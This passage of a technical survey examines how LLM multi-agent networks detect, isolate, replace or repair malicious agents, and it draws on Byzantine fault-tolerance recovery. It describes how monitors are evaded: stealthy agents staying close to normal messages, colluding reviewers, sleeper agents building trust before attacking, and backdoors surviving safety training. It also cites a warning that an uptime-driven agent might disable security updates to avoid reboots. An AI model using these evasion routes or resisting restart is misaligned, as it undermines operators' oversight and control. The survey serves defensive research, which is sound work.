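Graph-based detectors learn what a round of messages looks like. An asynchronous network has no rounds, and messages arrive late or out of order, so the graph no longer resembles those in training. The paper's abstract reports that AcMAS scored 0.55 higher than a baseline of 0.38 in this setting. That baseline matches the average of the two graph-based detectors; the lead over G-Safeguard alone is 0.50. G-Safeguard's results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.3, while those of AcMAS barely varied. AcMAS was also over 97 percent accurate on three other open models, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-30B.

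The prototype describes normal work on a particular kind of task, so the detector can fail when the task changes. When Xu and colleagues built the prototype from commonsense questions and then gave the agents tool-use tasks, AcMAS flagged every honest agent. Its F1 was still 0.49, the score a detector would get by flagging every agent if about a third were malicious. Adding 100 normal examples of the new task to the 100 old ones didn't help. Adding 200 reduced the false alarm rate to 16 percent, and adding 300 reduced it to 7 percent. They estimate that an operator who knows the task has changed can discard the old prototype and build a new one from 50 to 100 examples.

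AcMAS also tries to correct the agents it flags. It moves the activations part of the way towards the prototype and has the model write its response again:

h′ = h + λ(μ − h), where λ = (δ − 0.12) / (0.35 − 0.12), kept between 0 and 1.

An agent with a divergence of 0.235 gets λ = 0.5, so its activations move halfway. At 0.35 or above, they move all the way. The extra response adds about 12 percent to the model's running time, and only for flagged agents. On HotPotQA, where five specialised agents depend on one another, the share of exactly correct answers was 62.1 percent without an attack and 4.4 percent with one. Isolating the agents that G-Safeguard flagged raised it to 35.5 percent, while correction raised it to 61.9 percent.

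It is not obvious why this works so well. At full strength, the corrected state is the prototype, which is the same for every question and so can't contain the right answer. The answer presumably comes from the rest of the model, or from inputs the attacker didn't alter. Steering also changes only the response, so a poisoned memory remains and the agent may read it again on its next task.

Both detection and correction need access to the activations, which commercial providers don't normally give to customers. Xu and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems because companies often run sensitive tasks on open models they host themselves. But an attacker who runs a planted agent on their own machine could report false activations. Each model also needs its own prototype, and Xu and colleagues did not test networks in which agents run on different models. They leave open what happens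 when an attacker shifts an agent's activations gradually enough for the prototype to follow.

### Agents that hide their intent

A malicious agent can be polite and fluent and seem conscientious while it steers the group towards a slightly worse answer or wastes its time. In *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested four such strategies in teams of GPT-4o-mini agents. The most damaging one cut the accuracy of a team of equals on programming tasks from 84 to 51 percent. Under the same attack, accuracy fell from 56 to 31 percent as the number of agents rose from three to six.

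Their detector, AgentXposed, uses an LLM judge to rate each agent from 1 to 10 on six traits from personality psychology, including honesty and conscientiousness. The judge bases its first ratings on the agent's role and early messages, then updates them as the discussion goes on. If the ratings change by more than one point on average, the system asks the agent a series of questions, adapted to its previous answers and modelled on a police interrogation technique. It identifies the malicious agent by how far the ratings have moved from their initial values. The ratings of an agent that was malicious from its first message may therefore change little.

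AgentXposed detected openly malicious agents with an F1 above 0.89 in centralised teams. For agents that hid their intent, F1 fell to between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the strategy and the team's structure. Agents that merely slowed the group down were the hardest to catch, and in teams of equals the detector found only 56 percent of them. They did little harm to the answers (accuracy on a general knowledge exam fell from 85 to 83 percent) but increased the team's token use by 68 percent. According to Xie and colleagues, subtler attackers are generally harder to catch but do less immediate damage. This is somewhat reassuring where errors do harm gradually, but less so where one slightly wrong recommendation can do the damage, such as a bad dosage or an unsafe piece of code.

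Message-based detectors can test well and still miss malicious messages whose embeddings are close to those of honest ones. *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (Zhang, Zheng and Chen, 2026) considers a detector that accepts any message with a score of zero or more. If every honest message scores at least γ, and the score changes by at most L per unit of distance between embeddings, then the detector must accept any message within γ/L of an honest one, because its score can't fall below zero. With γ = 2 and L = 4, that distance is 0.5. Attackers that stand out during training allow the detector to learn a large γ, which increases this distance.

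Zhang and colleagues then tested attackers that stayed close to normal conversation. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing, the embedding-based signal scored 0.94 against obvious attackers in the first round. Against the subtler ones it scored 0.60, and by the third round this had fallen to 0.50 because honest agents had begun to repeat what the attacker told them, which left less difference to detect. The signal fell below a useful level after one round in a fully connected network, compared with three in a chain. Operators therefore have to isolate agents early, when they have the least evidence about each one.

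Zhang and colleagues instead used the model's own uncertainty as the signal. Their system blocks or discounts messages whose tokens the model chose with low confidence. The signal's score against the subtle attackers started at 0.83 but fell to 0.55 by round three. Blocking uncertain messages from the start kept it at 0.75, because less of the attacker's material spread. The method needs the model's token probabilities, which some commercial services supply.

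### Honest agents that look guilty

In the same experiments, accuracy under the subtle attacks was 38.3 percent with no defence but 23.3 percent with G-Safeguard when the agents used Llama 3.1 8B on a set of reasoning problems. Zhang and colleagues explain that a detector can remove honest messages and leave the attacker in place. This is a particular risk when honest agents disagree. In one test, honest messages that favoured different answers differed more from one another than from the attacker's, so a search for outliers could not reliably identify the attacker.

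An attacker can also deliberately frame an honest agent by getting it to carry out the harmful action, which *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) lists among an attacker's aims. The contribution scores can also lead to a victim being blamed. Wu and colleagues found that when their method missed the attacker, it flagged the agents that the attack had affected most. They point out that cutting off those agents still makes the network safer. This is true for the current task, but the attacker can still deceive other agents.

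An attacker can get an honest agent flagged without controlling the detector. It only has to know roughly what the detector treats as suspicious and make the agent do it. A behaviour score alone contains no evidence that could clear the agent. Signed logs can help, since they show which message the agent was acting on, and *PropGuard* (2026) tries to trace how harm spread so that it can treat the source.

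### Why most flags can be wrong

Even if malicious agents don't frame honest ones, most of the agents an accurate detector flags can be honest. Suppose a network has 100 agents, two of them malicious, and its detector catches 90 percent of malicious agents and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest ones. On average, it flags 1.8 malicious agents and 4.9 honest ones, so only about 27 percent of the agents it flags are malicious.

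The published tests don't show this problem because so many of their agents were malicious. The next table applies the average recall and false alarm rates from Xu and colleagues' tests to a network with two malicious agents in 100.

| Detector and setting | Malicious agents flagged (of 2) | Honest agents flagged (of 98) | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AcMAS, synchronous | 1.9 | 4.7 | 29% |
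| AcMAS, asynchronous | 1.9 | 5.7 | 25% |
| G-Safeguard, synchronous | 1.6 | 22.7 | 7% |
| G-Safeguard, asynchronous | 1.0 | 46.8 | 2% |
| BlindGuard, synchronous | 1.2 | 32.1 | 4% |
| BlindGuard, asynchronous | 0.8 | 53.5 | 1% |

At these rates, the graph-based detectors do no better in asynchronous networks than picking agents at random, which would be right 2 percent of the time. The rates come from a competitor's tests on attacks designed to be stealthy, and both detectors did better in their own papers. AcMAS, with an F1 of 0.94, still flags about three honest agents for every malicious one.

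Repeated checks make the problem of false alarms worse if a single flag is enough to isolate an agent. With a false alarm rate of 5 percent per check and independent errors, an honest agent has a 64 percent chance of being flagged at least once in 20 checks, so about 63 of the 98 honest agents would be isolated by then.

A second, independent check of the flagged agents makes the result much more reliable. If it has the same error rates, it confirms 1.62 of the 1.8 malicious agents and only 0.245 of the 4.9 honest ones, so about 87 percent of the agents flagged twice are malicious. Bayes' rule gives the same result. The odds that a given agent is malicious start at 2 to 98. A flag is 18 times as likely for a malicious agent as for an honest one (0.90 / 0.05), so each independent flag multiplies the odds by 18, giving 36 to 98 after the first and 648 to 98 after the second. However, the second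 check adds delay and reduces the share of malicious agents caught from 90 to 81 percent.

These figures assume that the two checks are independent. Suppose the second check still confirms 90 percent of the malicious agents but repeats half of the first check's false alarms. On average, it then confirms 1.62 malicious agents and 2.45 honest ones, so only 40 percent of the agents flagged twice are malicious. If it repeats all of the first check's decisions, that share stays at 27 percent no matter how many times it runs.

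Checks by similar models are likely to repeat each other's mistakes, and Yang and colleagues note that agreement between them can look like stronger evidence than it is. An honest agent with an odd writing style will probably look odd to two copies of the same judge, and a persuasive lie that fools one copy has a good chance of fooling the other. Even different kinds of signal can fail together. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, detection from embeddings and detection from the model's uncertainty were both close to chance by round three, because the attacker's material had spread and degraded both signals.

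A better second check uses evidence from a different source. If the first flag came from an agent's messages, the operators could rerun its tests, compare its claims with records from the service it used, or give the same task to an agent that has not seen the discussion. These checks are not fully independent either, but an unusual writing style will not make a test fail. Until the second result arrives, the first flag might justify withholding the agent's most dangerous permissions, or lowering its reputation score if the network keeps one, but it does not justify expelling the agent.

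### One monitor or many

A central monitor can observe the whole network, so it can detect patterns that no single agent could. Yang and colleagues write that an observer with a narrow view may miss behaviour that spans several agents, shared memory or a long period. G-Safeguard and BlindGuard need all the network's messages, and the contribution method also needs the final answer.

The central monitor is also a single point of failure. Yang and colleagues assume that an attacker may control the defence system itself. Whoever controls the monitor can clear every accomplice and isolate any honest agent, and the isolations will look like normal security measures. Broad access makes a compromise more damaging. Xie and colleagues describe an earlier system, PsySafe, in which a central "doctor" agent can read every agent's instructions and internal details, so compromising that one agent would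 expose them all. An LLM monitor must also read the attacker's messages to judge them, and those messages may contain instructions aimed at the monitor.

Peer monitoring divides the power to check agents among the agents themselves. Wu and colleagues compared their contribution method with two simpler defences from the earlier study of faulty agents. Challenger lets every agent question the others' work. Inspector adds an agent that reviews and corrects all messages, which makes it closer to a small central monitor. On exam questions, a flat network of five agents was 89 percent accurate without an attack and 76 percent accurate with one. Either defence raised accuracy under attack to about 80 percent, compared with 86 percent for the contribution method. Wu and colleagues explain that agents an attacker has already deceived will not question it much, and that Inspector fails once the attacker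 has deceived the reviewer.

Reviewers may also be working with the attacker. According to *GroupGuard* (2026), most research on defences has focused on agents acting alone rather than organised groups. Yang and colleagues give the example of two compromised agents coordinating through a message that looks normal to everyone else. If both then vouch for the same claim, they are wrongly counted as two independent witnesses.

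Colluding agents' influence over peer review depends on how many there are and who picks the reviewers. Suppose three randomly chosen peers review each agent and the majority decides. If two of 100 agents are malicious, they control an honest agent's panel only when both are on it, which happens about once in 1,600 reviews. If 20 are malicious, they control about one panel in ten and can use it to wrongly flag an honest agent or clear a malicious one. These odds no longer apply if agents can choose whom they review or an attacker can add new agents at will. Even a panel with no malicious members may reach the wrong verdict, because all three reviewers could be copies of the same model that have read the same misleading conversation.

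## Should a compromised agent be cut off, replaced or repaired?

After flagging an agent, a network can isolate it, replace it with a clean one, or repair it. Isolation stops the agent's messages quickly but leaves its work undone. Replacement gets the work done, as long as the new agent doesn't share the old one's fault. Repair preserves an honest agent's skills and knowledge, but it leaves an attacker inside the network if the diagnosis is wrong.

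### Cutting an agent off

Isolation can remove an agent's channels (edges in the network graph) or the whole agent (a node). G-Safeguard, by Wang and colleagues, still lets a flagged agent read messages. This does little harm if the agent is merely confused, but it lets a spying agent keep collecting information. BlindGuard, by Miao and colleagues, cuts off messages in both directions, but the agent can still use its tools and passwords, so operators also have to revoke its access.

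The disruption from cutting off an agent depends on the system's topology. Suppose six agents build software in a chain: agent 1 plans, 2 looks up documentation, 3 writes the code, 4 tests it, 5 reviews its security and 6 delivers it. Cutting off agent 3 stops the work of agents 1 and 2 from reaching agents 4 to 6, which then have nothing to work on. Only four of the ten pairs of remaining agents still have a route between them. Cutting off agent 6 leaves the other five connected, but none of them can deliver the software.

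In a star network of six agents, cutting off an outer agent leaves the other five able to communicate, but cutting off the hub leaves none of them able to. Even a connected network may be unable to finish the task. Losing an outer agent removes only one vote if all five answer the same question and the hub counts votes, but it stops the work if that agent had a job no other agent can do.

Laws and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *PANDA*, made at least one agent crash during every task in three existing systems, arranged as a star, a chain and a tree. These systems didn't replace the lost agents, and none completed a single task. Their own system, which brings in another capable agent, completed every task in all the topologies they tried. The tests used crashes rather than attacks, but an isolated agent looks much like a crashed one to the rest of the team.

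A second route helps only if it carries the evidence needed for the task. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) compared a chain with a flat design in which evidence can also travel along a direct branch. When one message failed to arrive, only the flat design still delivered the necessary evidence. Its advantage was small when the fault occurred before the evidence reached the direct branch. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Jia and colleagues in which designs with feedback loops neutralised more than 40 percent of the faults that made a linear pipeline collapse.

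Operators can also reroute work around the missing agent. In the chain of six, linking agent 2 to agent 4 reconnects the chain, but the tester still has no code to test. Removing agent 5 and linking 4 to 6 is more dangerous, because the team can then finish without a security review. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) investigates this kind of failure, in which agents work around a broken protection service and restore the workflow without the protection. Its remedy is to attach the security requirements to the task, keep them through each change of plan and check them again before any sensitive action takes effect.

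Published tests of pruning probably understate these drawbacks. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026) points out that G-Safeguard's original evaluation used agents that all had the same role, so the team could lose one without losing a skill. A system can also contain an attack but fail to recover from it. *Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (2026), a review, cites a simulation in which the experimenters switched off the return to a saved checkpoint. Containment stayed at 99.5 percent, but task success fell from 83.3 to 2.6 percent.

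Operators can reduce disruption by cutting only some of a suspect agent's channels. *MESA* (2026) ranked the channels of a customer-service network by how often attacks through them succeeded, and the top 20 percent accounted for 59 percent of the successful attacks. An operator could stop a suspect from writing to the agent that issues refunds while still letting it send drafts to a reviewer. The attacker may then try one of the channels left open, so partial cuts suit a suspect better than a proven attacker.

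The cut can be permanent or temporary. *GroupGuard* permanently removes an agent's outgoing channels, but only after a honeypot (a decoy that tempts attackers to reveal themselves) has confirmed that the agent is malicious. *Taming "Zombie" Agents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a standby state for agents that are hallucinating or lack some piece of knowledge. An agent on standby writes nothing new, and a learned policy can reactivate it in a later round. This method scored 2.33 percent better than strong alternatives and used 15 percent fewer tokens. But the other agents keep receiving a summary of the standby agent's last response, so if that response was malicious, standby would keep it in circulation.

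### Replacement: DynaTrust

*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that replaces sleeper agents. A small language model first screens each instruction that one agent sends another. If the instruction looks harmful or ambiguous, a jury of trusted agents with relevant expertise votes on whether to block it. The system weights each vote by the juror's trust score multiplied by its stated confidence.

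The verdict then changes the sender's own trust score:

T = α / (α + β)

Here α measures evidence of safe behaviour and β evidence of unsafe behaviour. A safe instruction adds w to α, and an unsafe one adds w × Ψ to β. The weight w is higher for critical tasks such as writing code, and the penalty factor Ψ is much larger than 1.

Suppose w is 1, Ψ is 10, and an agent has sent 20 safe instructions and no unsafe ones. One unsafe instruction lowers its trust from 1 to 20/30, or 0.67, and it would need to send 70 more safe ones to get back to 0.9. If it sends no more safe instructions, its fifth unsafe one lowers its trust to 20/70, or 0.29, which is below DynaTrust's isolation threshold of 0.3.

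The formula never discounts old evidence, so an agent with a long good record can send many unsafe instructions before it falls below the threshold. With the same numbers, an agent that has sent 100 safe instructions falls below it only after 24 unsafe ones, while an agent that has sent three safe instructions falls below it after one. A patient sleeper agent builds up such a long record, and an honest newcomer can lose its place because of a single mistaken verdict.

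When an agent's trust falls below 0.3, DynaTrust replaces it in three steps:

1. It starts a replica with the same role and capabilities but without the old agent's memory.
2. It connects the replica to the old agent's neighbours.
3. It removes all of the old agent's channels, incoming and outgoing.

In the paper's detailed description, the replica starts before the suspect is isolated, although the overview puts isolation first. Starting the replica first keeps the role filled but leaves the suspect active a little longer. An operator might accept that for an agent that formats reports, but prefer a short gap for one that can send payments. In either order, the replica starts without any honest knowledge the old memory held, and has to catch up from neighbours that have been receiving messages from a suspected attacker.

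Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust on programming tasks from HumanEval and malicious triggers from AdvBench, mixed five to one. They used four multi-agent frameworks and five language models. The next table gives the averages.

| Method | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed | Harmless tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Immediate isolation after one failed check | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
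| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

DynaTrust's rate of blocking attacks was 2.4 percentage points lower than immediate isolation's, but its completion rate on harmless tasks was 18.4 points higher. The false positive rate in the last column is the share of tasks, not agents, so it doesn't show how often DynaTrust replaced an honest agent.

An earlier defence, AgentShield, blocked 48.7 percent of the attacks, 43.7 percentage points fewer than DynaTrust (the paper's abstract gives 41.7). Li and colleagues explain that AgentShield judges each interaction separately, so a sleeper agent can spread its attack over several steps that each look ambiguous. AgentShield may do better on attacks it was built for. *MAS-Shield* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which appears to describe the same system under a new name, reports recovering 92.5 percent of the accuracy lost to attacks that included false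 information and hijacked roles. That figure is not directly comparable with the 48.7 percent, which measures attacks blocked.

It is unclear how much of DynaTrust's success comes from replacing agents, because Li and colleagues did not test a version that isolates agents without replacing them. They did test the screening model alone, the jury alone, and the whole system without the trust updates. In their longest example, which had 100 turns and 20 attacks, DynaTrust replaced the sleeper agent only at turn 69, at least 62 turns after its first attack. Until a malicious agent is replaced, the network depends on the screening model and jury to block individual instructions.

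### Mixed treatment: INFA-GUARD

DynaTrust replaces any agent whose trust falls too low, including an honest one that has passed on an attacker's material. In *INFA-GUARD*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) treat attackers differently from infected agents, which are honest agents that resisted the attack at first but later gave in. When they dealt with only the attackers in a preliminary experiment, the attack success rate after three rounds was 11 percent higher for poisoned memories, and 30 percent higher for manipulated tool results, than when they dealt with both groups.

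INFA-GUARD works in four stages:

1. For each agent, a graph neural network looks at the latest message, how it differs from the previous one, and the average of all messages so far. It estimates two probabilities: that the agent is an attacker, and that it is infected.
2. The system checks these estimates against the topology, since an infection has to arrive through a neighbour. If an apparently infected agent has no suspicious neighbours, is far from any known attacker and isn't getting worse, the system clears it. Otherwise, it also flags that agent's most suspicious neighbour.
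3. It replaces each attacker with a copy of the apparently honest agent that has the lowest attack probability. The copy includes that agent's model, role, memory and tools.
4. For each infected agent, a language model rewrites the reply to remove harmful content. The agent keeps its place and its channels.

The main tests used GPT-4o-mini agents in randomly connected networks. The next table shows the percentage of agents that gave wrong or malicious answers after three rounds.

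| Attack and test data | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-GUARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile instructions, commonsense questions (CSQA) | 59.3 | 31.7 | 23.3 |
| Hostile instructions, general knowledge (MMLU) | 41.0 | 17.5 | 15.0 |
| Hostile instructions, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 18.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Manipulated tool results (InjecAgent) | 67.5 | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| Poisoned memory (PoisonRAG) | 38.3 | 18.0 | 6.1 |

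The defence raised input token use by 7.2 percent and output token use by 9.3 percent. In networks of 50 agents, the share of bad answers fell from 10.2 to 9.2 percent over three rounds with the defence, but rose from 13.3 to 17.3 percent without one. Zhou and colleagues found that removing the mixed treatment reduced performance more than removing any other component.

Some of the improvement may come from the model that rewrites the replies. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o, a stronger model than the agents' GPT-4o-mini, and told it to give the correct answer as well as remove harmful content. G-Safeguard only cuts channels and has no stronger model to answer the question.

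Timing may matter even more. When *PropGuard* tested INFA-GUARD on manipulated tool results, also with GPT-4o-mini agents, 17.7 percent of agents still misbehaved, compared with 2.1 percent in the original test. But the agents in *PropGuard*'s tests exchanged messages for three rounds before any defence was applied, whereas INFA-GUARD normally acts after every round. On commonsense questions, 28.7 percent of agents misbehaved with INFA-GUARD, slightly more than the 27.3 percent with G-Safeguard.

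INFA-GUARD's method of replacement carries two risks. The first is that the attacker's role disappears, because the copy takes on the donor's role. In a team with one programmer, one tester and one security reviewer, a malicious reviewer might become a second programmer. The team would still have three agents and all its channels, but no security review. This matters little in tests where every agent answers the same question. The second risk, that the copy's vote is not independent of the donor's, applies even in those tests.

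The donor may also be an attacker that the detector missed. Suppose a team of eight has two attackers, and the detector catches one while the other looks no more suspicious than the six honest agents. The chance of copying the missed attacker is one in seven. An attacker that tries to look normal is more likely to be copied, because the system picks the least suspicious agent. The damage grows with the number of replacements, since all replacements in a round come from the same donor. If the detector catches three attackers and the system replaces them with copies of a fourth, the team has four attackers again, and this time the detector classifies them all as honest.

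A safer method would start each role from a clean template that operators had checked before the attack. DynaTrust's replica comes closer to this because it keeps the role and drops the memory. But operators would still need to know that the role's instructions, model and tools were clean.

### The case for repair

Many agents are compromised only by something they read. Repair lets such an agent keep its role, its channels and its uncorrupted knowledge of the task. Repair also does less harm when a detector flags an honest agent by mistake. Rewriting that agent's reply may waste some tokens or introduce an error, but the team keeps the agent.

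*PropGuard* directly compares repair with isolation. The system traces harmful content back through messages, memories and tool results to the earliest harmful step. It repairs that step, for example by cleaning the memory or running the tool again, and then has the affected agents redo their later work in order. For the comparison, the experimenters kept the detection and tracing but replaced the repair with pruning.

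| Attack | Groups that resisted, with repair | Groups that resisted, with pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile instructions | 83.3% | 76.7% |
| Manipulated tool results | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| Poisoned memory | 93.3% | 85.0% |

Pruning also left a larger share of individual agents giving wrong or malicious answers under all three attacks. This is probably because pruning stops new harmful messages but doesn't correct the work that other agents have already based on the old ones, and it also removes honest contributions.

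These attacks were well suited to repair because they changed what the agents read, not their models, so the agents could redo the work once the bad input was removed. An agent that an attacker controls directly would accept the corrected input and keep attacking. Redoing the work also can't undo an email that has been sent or a payment that has been made.

Repairing an agent's output can leave the cause of the problem in place. If INFA-GUARD rewrites a reply that came from a poisoned memory, the memory is still there for the next task. AcMAS's corrections have the same limitation. Operators also have to clean the memory and find out how the harmful content got there.

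A backdoor, the implanted behaviour of a sleeper agent, is even harder to remove. Li and colleagues cite research on deceptive models whose hidden behaviour survived safety training. If safety training can leave such behaviour in place, clearing the model's memory is unlikely to remove it.

### Replicas that inherit the fault

Replacement avoids these problems only if the new agent differs from the old one in the part that was compromised. A new copy of a backdoored model still has the backdoor, even if its memory is empty. A new agent is also compromised if it reuses a poisoned instruction or a tool that returns false results. The next table compares how the two replacement methods and the rewriting of replies deal with faults in different parts of an agent.

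| Faulty part | DynaTrust's replica | INFA-GUARD's copy of another agent | Rewriting the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Starts without the old memory | Loses the old memory but takes over the donor's | Fault remains |
| Role instructions | Inherits the fault, unless operators restore a clean version | Loses the old role but takes over the donor's | Fault remains |
| Model | Inherits the fault if it runs on the same model | Inherits the fault if the donor runs on the same model | Fault remains |
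| Tool | Inherits the fault if it uses the same tool | Inherits the fault if the donor uses the same tool | Fault remains |

If every agent in a network runs on the same model, replacing an agent with a copy of any other won't remove a fault in that model. DynaTrust's results don't show how it would handle such a fault. Li and colleagues designated some agents as attackers and had a separate model write their malicious material, but the agents themselves ran on ordinary commercial models such as GPT-4o, so a replica had no backdoor to inherit.

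With a real backdoor, replacing the agent would work only until the next trigger. DynaTrust would also give each replica a clean trust score, even though the fault remains. Its trust formula offers some protection, because a replica with a short record loses trust quickly. But the next replica would have the same fault, so the network could keep replacing agents without getting any safer. If two replicas failed in the same way on the same kind of input, that would be a strong sign that the fault is in something they share.

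Operators can change the shared part by using a model from a different family, restoring the instructions from a trusted version, or getting the same information through a different tool. This takes more work than starting a copy. A different model may be worse at the job, and AcMAS would need a new prototype for it. Changing the model also doesn't help if the new one reads the same poisoned web page, so operators need some idea of where the fault lies before they choose a replacement.

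### Choosing under uncertainty

When the cause is clear, so is the response, but operators usually have only a flag and a probability. Suppose wrongly removing an honest agent costs H, and leaving a malicious one in place costs M. If the agent is malicious with probability p, removing it is the better choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × H.

In the earlier example of 100 agents with two attackers, an agent flagged once had a 27 percent chance of being malicious. At that probability, removing the agent makes sense only if missing an attacker does more than 2.7 times as much harm as losing an honest agent. A second, independent flag raises the probability to 87 percent, and removal then makes sense even if missing an attacker does only about 0.15 times as much harm.

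Having a clean replacement ready lowers H, the harm from a wrongful removal. If it cuts H to a tenth, operators can act on the first flag whenever the harm from a missed attacker exceeds 0.27 times the original H. Without a replacement, they would have to wait for more evidence while the suspect kept working. The benefit disappears if the replacement has the same fault, because the removal then disrupts the team and still leaves an attacker in it.

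When no replacement is available, repair can help locate the fault. Operators can block the suspect's most dangerous channels, clean its memory and give it harmless work. If the bad behaviour returns without any new hostile input, the fault probably lies in the model, the instructions or a tool, and cleaning the memory again won't help. If it doesn't return, a poisoned memory is a more likely cause, but a sleeper agent waiting for its trigger would look the same.

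## How can agents be removed without stopping the system?

Removing an agent takes away its work and, in a network that votes, its vote. In the earlier network of four, a decision needs three votes. Taking the honest member B offline for an hour leaves only two honest votes, so the malicious D can stall the service for that hour by staying silent.

Even taking D offline means that one crash among the other three machines would stop every decision. To take members out of service safely, operators need more spares than they might expect.

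### Restarting every member on a schedule

Castro and Liskov faced this problem because they wanted to restart healthy members regularly. Their basic protocol works as long as fewer than a third of the members turn malicious over the system's lifetime. This guarantee is weak for a system that runs for years, because an attacker who breaks into one of four replicas (members that run the same program and vote on each result) in January can wait and break into a second in June. Detection may not help, because a compromised replica can behave correctly in the meantime.

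Their solution, proactive recovery, restarts every replica periodically, whether or not anyone suspects it:

1. A timer that the attacker can't change without physical access interrupts the replica and hands control to a small recovery program in read-only memory.
2. The recovery program saves the replica's data, checks its code against a stored fingerprint and reboots. If the code has changed, the program fetches a correct copy from the other replicas.
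3. The replica discards its old keys and issues new ones. The others reject messages that use the old keys, so an attacker who copied them can no longer impersonate it.
4. The replica compares its data with the other replicas' data and replaces anything corrupt or out of date.

The replica keeps its data through the restart because it may well have been healthy. Wiping a healthy replica would make it faulty, and if f others were already malicious, the system would then have more faulty replicas than it can tolerate.

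With these restarts, the limit of one third applies to each window of time instead of the system's lifetime. The window lasts 2Tₖ + Tᵣ, where Tₖ is the longest time between key changes and Tᵣ is the longest time between a replica's compromise and its recovery. If replicas change keys every 15 seconds and recover within five minutes of a compromise, the window is five and a half minutes. The attacker who needed five months between break-ins would lose the first replica long before gaining the second. In *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System*, an earlier account of the same work, Castro and Liskov report that windows of 2 to 10 minutes had little effect on response times.

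Replicas also discard incomplete sets of votes whenever they change keys. Otherwise, a replica that collected votes for long enough could end up with more than f bad ones, each from a member that was compromised when it voted but has since recovered.

A restart removes what the attacker left on the machine but does not fix the weakness that let the attacker in, so an attacker who can automate the break-in may compromise too many replicas within one window. Step 4 is also harder with LLM agents because it relies on every replica holding the same data. A planner and a security reviewer have different memories, so neither can check its memory against the other's. If they keep their memories through a restart, any malicious content in those memories may survive.

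### Why four replicas become six

A network of 3f + 1 members can cope with silence from its f malicious members, but has no room for honest ones that are silent because they are restarting. Sousa (2007), in *Proactive Resilience*, showed that a network needs at least 3f + 2k + 1 members to stay available with up to f malicious and up to k restarting at the same time. The bound follows from the earlier argument about overlapping quorums, with a smaller quorum:

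- The f malicious members may stay silent while k others restart. The system therefore has to be able to decide after hearing from n − f − k members.
- Any two quorums of that size have at least 2(n − f − k) − n = n − 2f − 2k members in common.
- Up to f of those may be malicious, so only n − 3f − 2k are certain to be honest.
- At least one honest member must have taken part in both decisions. So n − 3f − 2k must be at least 1, which gives n ≥ 3f + 2k + 1.

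With one malicious replica (f = 1) and one restarting (k = 1), the system needs six replicas and a quorum of four. If the malicious replica stays silent during the restart, the other four can still decide. Any two quorums share at least two members, and at most one of those is malicious, so at least one honest member belongs to both and won't endorse contradictory decisions.

Five replicas are too few to tolerate one attacker while another replica restarts. If a decision needs four votes, the attacker can stall the system by staying silent, because only three replicas are left to vote. If it needs three, two groups of three may share only one member, and that member could be the attacker.

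Each restarting replica requires two extra members because different replicas may be restarting during different decisions. If one replica misses the first decision and another misses the next, fewer honest members take part in both.

Sousa simulated earlier designs that had only 3f + 1 replicas and found long outages in several realistic scenarios. The outages were worst when restarts were slow or the attacker was nearly as strong as the designers had assumed.

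For LLM agents, six replicas means six agents doing the same job. A team of six with one planner, one programmer and so on has no other agents in any role to outvote a malicious one. Running every role six times would cost about six times as much, so operators might do it only for a critical step such as approving payments. If all six replicas run on one model, they could still turn malicious together.

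### Restarting on suspicion

If replicas restart only on a fixed schedule, a malicious one stays in the system until its turn, even if every other replica can tell that it is flooding the network with junk. *Highly Available Intrusion-Tolerant Services with Proactive-Reactive Recovery*, by Sousa, Bessani and colleagues, describes a system in which the other replicas can force an early restart. The system also keeps the scheduled restarts, to remove undetected attackers.

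A forced restart requires reports from f + 1 different replicas, where f is the number of malicious replicas the system is designed to tolerate, so the malicious ones can't trigger it on their own. Each report is either a detection, meaning the reporting replica is certain, or a suspicion. If f + 1 replicas report detections, at least one of them is honest, and the accused replica restarts immediately. This restart doesn't threaten the service because the system already allows for the loss of f malicious replicas.

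If there are enough reports but too few detections, the accused replica may be healthy. With f = 1, a healthy but slow replica can be restarted if one malicious replica reports it and one honest replica mistakes its slowness for a fault. Restarts without enough detections therefore wait for reserved slots in the schedule, so that no more than k healthy replicas are offline at once.

The reserved slots make the schedule longer. If one restart takes time T_D, a full round of restarts takes

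T_P = ⌈n/k⌉ × (⌈f/k⌉ + 1) × T_D,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With six replicas, f = k = 1 and two-minute restarts, a round takes 24 minutes, compared with 12 without the reserved slots. Restarting two replicas at a time would shorten it to 16 minutes but would require eight replicas. The system thus responds faster to attackers it notices, but gives hidden ones more time between restarts.

The attacker must not be able to delay a restart. If a compromised replica controls its own restarts, it can slow down its clock and stay in place while the attacker breaks into others. Sousa proved that a system with no timing guarantees can't ensure that the number of compromised replicas stays within the limit. Sousa and colleagues therefore attach a small trusted component to each replica, for example on a tamper-proof card, to trigger restarts. These components have their own clocks and communicate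 over a separate network.

Castro and Liskov's protected timer starts each recovery on time, but an attacker who floods the network can make the recovery take longer. Their replicas can time one another's recoveries and alert an administrator if one takes too long.

For LLM agents, the equivalent is a restart service that runs outside the agents' environment and that no agent has permission to change. An agent's goal may give it a reason to avoid a restart. *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, joint guidance from Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and agencies from four other countries, warns that an agent told to maximise uptime might disable security updates to avoid reboots (US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency [CISA], 2026).

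### Removing an LLM agent while it works

Most LLM agents have no identical replicas, so operators have to hand over a suspect agent's job while its tasks are under way. The following order is meant to keep the role filled, take away the suspect's power quickly, and preserve evidence, but it is not an established standard.

1. Start a clean substitute, as DynaTrust does with its replicas, and give it its own identity and keys.
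2. Stop new work from going to the suspect and send it to the substitute.
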